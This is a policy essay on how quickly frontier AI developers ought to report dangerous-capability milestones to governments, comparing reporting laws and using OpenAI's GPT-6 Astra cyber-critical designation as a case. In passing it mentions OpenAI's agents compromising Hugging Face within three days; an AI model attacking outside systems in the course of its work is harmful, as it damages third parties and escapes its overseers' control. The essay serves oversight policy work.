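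A developer can conclude that it can't rule out a crossing much more easily than it can confirm that a model has crossed the threshold. A few high scores and the doubts of some experts may be enough. If a law required reports only of confirmed crossings, regulators might have received no report on either Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent when the companies released them. If the law also covered precautionary designations, regulators would have received reports on both, along with some on models that were never dangerous.

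A designation also has a date, because the company changes its protections in response. Officials can check that date more easily than the date an executive became convinced. Some companies might avoid designating models if each designation required a report, although a company that releases a model without extra protections also takes a risk.

### The two deadlines applied to GPT-6 Astra

Astra is a useful case because OpenAI published the dates of both a precautionary designation and a confirmation. On Friday 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, a conclusion it had come to the night before. On Tuesday 1 September, 25 days after that announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold.

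The table applies the seven-day deadline in Moran's bill and the four-business-day deadline in Form 8-K and ARI's blueprint to each date, whether or not the wording of those documents would cover the event.

| Start of the reporting window | Seven days end | Four business days end |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 6 August, preliminary conclusion | 13 August | 12 August |
| Friday 7 August, first announcement | 14 August | 13 August |
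| Tuesday 1 September, confirmation | 8 September | 8 September |

The two periods give the same deadline in September because Monday the 7th was Labor Day. In August, their deadlines are one day apart. Starting the period at the confirmation instead of the first announcement postpones the deadline by 25 or 26 days.

If the seven days ran from 7 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 14 August that Astra might have reached the threshold, before it could have confirmed this. Four days after that deadline, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence "preliminary".

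If the four business days ran from 1 September, the report would have been due five days after the model's release on 3 September. OpenAI announced the finding before the release, but a less open company could have waited until customers were using the model and still met the deadline. A reporting window that starts at confirmation would therefore also need to require a report before release if the model is released before the window ends.

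The testing probably didn't need all 25 days. OpenAI was tightening its security at the same time, and on 18 August many training and evaluation jobs involving Astra were still on hold. The model's two attacks on the browser and its attack on the operating system took at most 53 hours in total. But OpenAI also had to build the new test and strengthen its safeguards, and it hasn't said when it finished each step.

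Without waiting for confirmation, the company had by 7 August begun pausing work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and monitoring the model's use of tools company-wide. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. Evidence strong enough to make a company interrupt its own work is probably strong enough to justify a short notice to the government, as long as the notice describes the result as unconfirmed.

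### When the first sign appeared

OpenAI had its first internal indication that Astra might be at the Critical level before 6 August, but it has not published the date. The best evidence is its statement on 7 August that its latest evaluations "over the past few days" had shown significant advances. If OpenAI got the first worrying score on Monday 3 August, for example, a deadline of four business days would have fallen on Friday 7 August and a deadline of seven days on Monday 10 August. OpenAI's announcement would have met both.

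The word "latest" implies that OpenAI had tested Astra before, but OpenAI hasn't described those earlier results. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) mentions that the model was in use by 2 August, when OpenAI said in a post that Astra had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems. Those solutions could have prompted someone to check whether Astra could break into computers, though they don't show that it could. OpenAI also paused some of Astra's training after the July attack on Hugging Face, so a version of the model may have been available for testing that month.

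If a hacking test had produced a suspicious score on Monday 20 July, a seven-day window starting with that score would have ended on 27 July, and the announcement on 7 August would have been 11 days late. OpenAI has published nothing that confirms this happened or rules it out. The dates should be in the company's evaluation logs.

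## How the rules compare and how long a window should be

The table compares the existing rules and the proposals, roughly in the order their clocks would start. "Time for analysis" means the time a company can take before the clock starts.

| Rule | Clock start | First report due | Time for analysis | Follow-up reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 CFR Part 830, US aircraft accidents | The accident | Immediately | None | Written report within 10 days |
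| Form 8-K, most items | The event | 4 business days | None | For some items, a cost estimate within 4 business days of making it |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | The model meets the condition, or the provider knows it will | 2 weeks | None | None set |
| EU Regulation 376/2014, aviation | An individual becomes aware | 72 hours, plus 72 hours for the employer | None | Preliminary results in 30 days, final results in 3 months |
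| NIS2, EU cyber incidents | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | No fixed limit | Fuller notice at 72 hours, final report within a month of that notice |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Reasonable certainty of a breach | 72 hours | A "short" investigation | In phases, without fixed dates |
| Code of Practice, incidents | Awareness that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | No fixed limit | Every 4 weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution |
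| SB 53, incidents | Discovery | 15 days | No fixed limit | Optional |
| US critical-infrastructure act, not yet in force | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Hours, under the proposed rule | Updates as facts emerge |
| Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act bill | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | No fixed limit | Amendments as necessary, under the FRONTIER Act |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill | Knowledge or reasonable belief | 7 days | No fixed limit | Required, without fixed dates |
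| 16 CFR 1115.14, consumer products | Information that reasonably supports finding a defect | 24 hours | 10 working days | No fixed date |
| New York's RAISE Act | Facts that support a reasonable belief, or a determination | 72 hours | No fixed limit | Optional |
| ARI's blueprint | A material change, or its discovery | 4 business days | Not stated | Quarterly filings |
| 10 CFR Part 21, nuclear parts | An officer learns of the defect | 2 days | 60 days, plus 5 working days to tell the officer | Written report within 30 days |
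| 14 CFR 21.3, aircraft faults | The manufacturer's determination | 24 hours | No limit | No fixed date |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The company's finding that an incident is material | 4 business days | No fixed limit, but no unreasonable delay | Within 4 business days of learning missing facts |
| Anthropic's former rule for internal models | The company's determination | 30 days | No limit | None set |
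| Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators | The end of the assessment | 72 hours | No fixed limit | None described in press reports |
| Code of Practice, model reports | Completion of the updated report | 5 business days | A "reasonable" time | At least every 6 months for the most capable models |
| Quarterly summaries in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act | A date on the schedule | Every 3 months | Up to 3 months | The next summary |

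### How the clock start changes the delay

In the hypothetical virus case, a trial on 26 April 2027 showed that a model helped novices, and an executive determined on 19 May that it had crossed the company's threshold. A 15-day window starting with the trial would end on 11 May. A three-day window starting with the determination would end on 22 May, so officials would hear 11 days later despite the shorter window. Cutting the window from 15 days to three moves the deadline 12 days earlier, while starting it at the trial instead of the determination moves the deadline 23 days earlier.

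An early federal draft gave developers 15 days from discovery to report. The FRONTIER Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post about the bill, calls "probably a good call". The bill also starts the clock when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief. That change may matter too, because a company can argue for weeks about when it "discovered" something that its engineers had already written down.

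New York's official text, the State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), gives a developer 72 hours from a determination "or" from learning facts that support a reasonable belief. These two starting points explain why descriptions of the law disagreed, but the text doesn't specify which one applies when the dates differ. If the same wording covered the virus trial, the report would be due on either 29 April or 22 May. A court would probably choose the earlier date, since otherwise a developer could avoid the reasonable-belief deadline by postponing its determination. Adding "whichever comes first" would remove the ambiguity. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief starting point, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

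The threshold for reporting can also change when the clock starts. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* explains that a company must therefore work out when an incident crosses it. Suppose a company confirms at noon on Monday 2 November 2026 that a thief has copied some customers' addresses, and learns at noon on Tuesday 10 November that the files also held their bank details. Under the current GDPR, the notice is due on Thursday 5 November. Under the proposed version, the company might have nothing to report until it learned of the bank details, and the 96 hours would then end on Saturday 14 November. The notice would then be due nine days later than under the current rule, although the proposal extends the deadline by only one day.

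### Whether to wait for a second test

A developer with a worrying result can report it at once or test again first. Suppose developers test 1,000 models, 100 of which have crossed a threshold. Suppose also that the test detects 90 per cent of real crossings (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other models (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 90 of the 100 models that crossed and 90 of the 900 that didn't, so a model with a single positive result has a 50 per cent chance of having crossed.

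The developers now give all 180 flagged models a second test that is as accurate as the first and whose errors are independent. It flags 81 of the 90 real crossings and nine of the 90 others, so a model that tests positive twice is 90 per cent likely to be a real crossing.

If the second test takes five days, waiting for it has one benefit and two costs. It prevents 81 false reports, which is 0.45 for each of the 180 positive results. It delays news of 90 real crossings by five days each, for a total of 450 days, or 2.5 days per positive result. It also leads the developers to drop nine real crossings because the second test missed them, which is 0.05 per positive result. Waiting pays when

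0.45F > 2.5D + 0.05M

F is the harm from a false report, including needless alarm, restrictions that officials impose by mistake, and damage to the company's reputation. D is the harm from each day's delay in reporting a real crossing, during which the company may give the model more work and access while officials make no preparations. M is the harm from wrongly dropping a real crossing, beyond the harm from the five days of delay already counted.

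Nobody has measured these harms, but it helps to express them in days of delay. Suppose a developer that drops a real crossing discovers its mistake 80 days after the second test, so that M equals 80D. The right-hand side is then 2.5D + 4D, or 6.5D, and waiting is better only if a false report does more harm than about 14 days' delay. The few dropped crossings account for more of the harm from waiting than the five-day delay does, so a rule that lets developers wait should require them to keep a record of the results they drop.

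By the same calculation, the longest wait worth accepting is 0.9F/D − 0.1M/D days. If a false report is as bad as 20 days' delay, the developer should wait up to ten days for the second test. If it is only as bad as ten days' delay, the limit falls to one day. Below about nine days' delay, the developer should report immediately.

### What makes a false report cheaper

A confidential first notice can lower F because a mistake in it need not frighten the public or move a share price. A right to correct the notice lowers F further, since officials can stop preparing as soon as the second test comes back negative. Both changes shorten the wait a developer can justify. Taking a month to be certain may be reasonable before a public announcement but too long before a private notice to an official.

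Legal protection has a similar effect. The seven-day bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would keep a report out of court, along with any messages and drafts that a company writes solely to prepare it. Filing a report wouldn't waive trade-secret protection or attorney-client privilege. This matters because a company may fear a careless email about a possible bioweapon more than the short form it sends to the government.

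IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of a paper led by Noam Kolt at the University of Toronto, suggests removing the developer's name from reports that could damage its reputation. This would work poorly for a first notice, because officials can't check a model without knowing whose it is. It would work better when the government shares the finding with other developers, though competitors might still guess the name because there are so few companies at the frontier.

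*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a federal reporting hub that would also take reports of dangerous capabilities. Its forms would allow a lot of information but require very little, and a contributor could reveal its identity only to the hub's staff. This design suits a first notice, which a company could file before it knew what a score meant.

Wider sharing can undo some of the benefit. The FRONTIER Act would let every state's attorney general opt in to receive developers' reports, which would be harder to keep confidential if dozens of offices had them. A milestone rule could send the first notice to one federal office and let the states see it after the company has confirmed or withdrawn it.

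The calculation also assumes that getting a report sooner is useful. If the agency took two weeks to start reading each report, a five-day delay by the developer would do no harm, and lawmakers would do better to hire staff than to shorten the window.

### When the numbers change

The result depends heavily on how likely a crossing was before the test. Developers may test many early versions of models that are unlikely to have crossed the milestone. If only one in 100 has crossed it, a single positive result makes a crossing about 8 per cent likely, and a second raises this to 45 per cent. If developers reported every odd score from those tests, most of the reports officials received would be mistaken.

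If a model is already expected to be near the threshold, the chance that it has crossed might be 50 per cent before the test. One positive result would raise that to 90 per cent. Waiting five days for another test would then be worthwhile only if F exceeded 50D + M. With the same M as before, that is 130 days' delay, about nine times the earlier threshold for waiting. A developer that has publicly warned of an approaching milestone, as OpenAI did before it released ChatGPT agent, should therefore get less time to check a positive result.

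The tests must also be independent. If both used problems that the model had seen in training, the second could repeat the first one's mistake and leave the chance of a crossing at 50 per cent. Five days would be better spent building a few new problems than rerunning the old ones. A follow-up report should therefore explain what changed between the tests.

### How far AI moves during the window

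Another way to judge a window is by how much AI is likely to improve before it ends. If a measure of ability doubles every T days, it grows by a factor of 2^(W/T) during a window of W days. METR's estimates of January 2026 implied that the length of tasks AI models could complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates, including Anthropic's, are closer to four months (about 122 days). METR corrected its method in March and lowered its figures for recent models, so growth was probably a little slower than the 89-day estimate implies.

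| Window | Growth if ability doubles every 89 days | Growth if ability doubles every 122 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 7 days | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| 15 days | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| 91 days | 103% | 68% |

For example, if the best model could do 12-hour tasks at the start of the window and the faster trend continued, the best model three days later could do tasks only 17 minutes longer. After 15 days, the best model could do tasks of about 13 and a half hours, and after 91 days, just over 24 hours.

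On this measure, giving a developer seven days instead of three makes little difference. Even the 12.4 per cent for a 15-day window is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimates, whose upper end is often about double the main figure. But a quarterly report could describe a model that is about to become obsolete. Counting from OpenAI's confirmation for GPT-6 Astra instead of its announcement 25 days earlier would add 15 to 21 per cent, more than a 15-day window adds.

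Task length is only a rough proxy for risk. METR measures it mostly on software work, so it is weak evidence of whether a model can guide a beginner through growing a virus. Risk can also rise suddenly. A model that can complete only nine of the ten steps in an attack may be nearly harmless on its own. A small improvement that lets it complete the tenth can add more risk than a doubling of task length would for a model that gets stuck at step three.

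The growth figures also measure progress across the industry, while the reported model stays much the same. The harm that one model can do in a week depends on how many copies are running and what they can reach. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face within three days, a period in which the table shows growth of about 2 per cent. If a model is already in wide internal use, each day before the report can therefore allow far more harm than the growth figures suggest.

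### One report or several

A legislature could require one quick report, one slow report or a staged report. To compare them, suppose a mistaken final report does 20 units of harm, each day's delay does one and a wrongly dropped crossing does 80. A single report counts as the company's final word. The first notice in a staged report is labelled unconfirmed, so suppose a mistake in it does only two units of harm. The table gives the average harm per positive result on the first test.

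| Design | False reports | Delay | Dropped crossings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report, before the second test | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| One report, after the second test | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Unconfirmed notice, then a report after the second test | 2 | 0 to 2.5 | 0 to 4 | 2 to 8.5 |

The quick report does worst here because half of the reports are wrong. The slow report avoids most of these mistakes, but officials learn of real crossings five days late and never hear of those the second test misses.

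The loss under the staged report depends on what officials do with the first notice. If they ignore it and accept every withdrawal, the loss is 8.5 units, more than under the slow report. If they use it to prepare, and ask for a third test when the first two disagree, they can avoid part of the 6.5 units lost to delay and dropped crossings. Avoiding just one of those 6.5 units, or about 15 per cent, would make the two reports equal. A competent office should manage that, for example by arranging for an outside evaluator to test the model that week.

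A different design could be better if the invented costs were different. If a mistaken first notice cost ten units instead of two, perhaps because such notices often leaked, the staged report would cost between six and 12.5 units, and waiting for the second test might be better. Officials' ability to keep a secret may therefore matter more than whether the window is four business days or seven days.

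### A timetable for a staged report

Seven days is a reasonable deadline for the first notice. A company can finish the fastest useful checks, such as repeating a test and looking for cheating, in a week. A 72-hour deadline would bring the notice only four days sooner and could force a small evaluation team to report before it had ruled out a broken test. Fifteen days would allow a more careful measurement, but the company can include that measurement in its next report.

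The clock should start when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that a model has crossed a threshold. The notice could be one page. In it, the company would name the model, the test and the software that connected the two, and give the date of the first suspicious result. It would also describe how widely it was using the model and estimate roughly how likely it was that the model had crossed the threshold. That estimate would stop officials from treating a 50 per cent chance as a certainty, and over the years they could check how accurate each company's estimates were.

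Thirty days after the clock started, the company would report whether it had confirmed the crossing, found a mistake or not yet reached a conclusion. A company still investigating would report again every 30 days. In the virus case, the clock would start with the trial on 26 April, and the first notice would be due on 3 May. The next report would be due on 26 May, a week after the executive's determination.

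If the clock for GPT-6 Astra had started with OpenAI's announcement on 7 August, the 30-day report would have been due on 6 September. OpenAI confirmed the result five days before that. Astra is a single case and its testing had the company's full attention, so other investigations may well take longer than 30 days, which the repeated reports allow for.

The company should not give more staff access to the model until it has sent the first notice. This limit lasts at most a week for a company that reports on time, and it gives managers a reason to file early. After that, a safety framework or a separate law can govern how the company uses the model, so the reporting deadline doesn't need to.

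### Too many notices

The European Commission wants companies to report fewer breaches and to have longer to report them, partly because the current rule burdens regulators as well as companies, according to Slaughter and May's *What changes does the Digital Omnibus make to the EU GDPR*. An AI agency could have the same problem if every high score produced a notice, because officials who had read 50 mistaken notices might skim the next one.

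However, few companies train frontier models, so the number of reports should be small. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, that were publicly known to meet California's definition of a frontier developer as of 26 January 2026. Others may have met the definition without publishing how much computation they used. Even ten developers reporting every month would send only 120 notices a year. Croxton and colleagues estimated that their hub, which would accept reports of many other kinds of AI incident from anyone, would cost $10 million to $25 million a year.

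If notices still piled up, a regulator should change the milestones before lengthening the window. A longer window delays important notices along with trivial ones, whereas a better threshold removes some of the trivial ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments build in ways to update thresholds and, if necessary, replace the underlying measure. For example, once every new model passed a hacking test, a regulator could stop requiring reports of that result and choose a harder test.

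### Premature claims

Some companies might report too eagerly. A start-up looking for investors could benefit from a rumour that the government was examining its model's extraordinary abilities. An honest company could also embarrass itself by reporting a milestone and then finding that a fault in the test had produced the result.

Keeping the notice confidential removes most of its publicity value. The law could also bar a company from citing an unconfirmed notice in its marketing. Listing unconfirmed results under a separate heading on the form would limit confusion if the form leaked.

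The law should still punish deliberate falsehoods. The official text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, bars developers from knowingly making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression in the public reports that accompany new models. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Extending these rules to milestone notices would protect the company with the faulty test but not the start-up that invented a danger.

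### A reward for not testing

If the reporting window starts only when a developer knows its model has crossed the threshold, the developer has an incentive to test less often. Even a diligent developer misses some crossings. In the illustration, the first test missed ten of the 100 models that had actually crossed, and no reporting window would have helped with those.

The best rule is to set fixed testing dates. The longest delay is then roughly the time between tests plus the reporting window. A developer that tests every 30 days and has 15 days to report will tell officials within 45 days of a model gaining an ability, provided the test detects it, while one that tests every 91 days and has three days to report could take 94 days. The law should also require a test before a developer gives a new model to most of its staff, because a missed ability matters more from then on.

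"Should have known" wording would then deal with skipped tests by starting the clock when the developer learned the relevant facts or when a required test would have revealed them, whichever came first. Suppose a company had to run a hacking test on 1 June 2027 but waited until 20 July, when the model passed. The clock would start on 1 June, so the seven-day notice would be due on 8 June. A notice sent on 27 July, a week after the test, would be 49 days late.

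The model might have gained the ability only in July, after further training. The company could defend itself by testing a saved copy from 1 June. If that copy failed with equally good tools, the company's notice would have been on time, though the company would still have skipped a required test. The law would need to require developers to save such copies, which they often do anyway in case a training run goes wrong.

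A "should have known" standard can also be unfair, because in hindsight someone can nearly always think of a test that would have revealed the danger. The standard should therefore cover only what a developer would have learned from tests that the law or its own framework required, or from obvious warnings such as a detailed report from an outside researcher.

Auditors could check whether a developer ran its tests on schedule. Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Skadden says the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Illinois act and explain each deviation. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit of whether a large developer follows its own framework. If the framework listed testing dates, an auditor could compare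 them with the evaluation logs in an afternoon. A regulator would still need to set a minimum testing frequency, because otherwise a company could comply by scheduling only one test a year.

### The case for waiting months

Greenblatt, who prefers quarterly reports, would probably let companies wait a few months, as long as AI progress has not accelerated dramatically. A delay that long gives a company time to decide what to disclose and makes the report less likely to reveal its next product. Companies would also resist the rule less, which matters if the alternative is no rule at all.

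Greenblatt's argument depends on a safety buffer. If a company's safeguards are good enough for any model it could plausibly train in the next six months, officials can rely on evidence from earlier models. News that the latest model has crossed a threshold is then less urgent, because the company has already prepared for it. He expects this to work while progress is fairly slow and continuous.

The buffer is a good idea, but it's demanding at the current pace. With task length doubling every 89 to 122 days, safeguards with a six-month buffer would have to cope with models that complete tasks about three to four times as long as current models can. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules, which suggests that it didn't have such a buffer in August 2026. A regulator could give developers more time to report if they showed they had a buffer, but it would first need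 a way to check.

Greenblatt's reasons for delay are also much stronger for public disclosure than for a confidential notice. A one-page notice takes little time to write and reveals nothing to competitors unless it leaks. His concern that staff would rush the required work is a good reason to keep the notice to one page and leave the full analysis for later. In the virus case, the developer could tell officials about the result by 3 May and wait until late July to tell the public.

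Greenblatt would want faster reports if AI began to speed up its own development. Developers would probably see that change first, but a quarterly rule would let them wait three months before telling the officials who decide whether quarterly reports are still enough.
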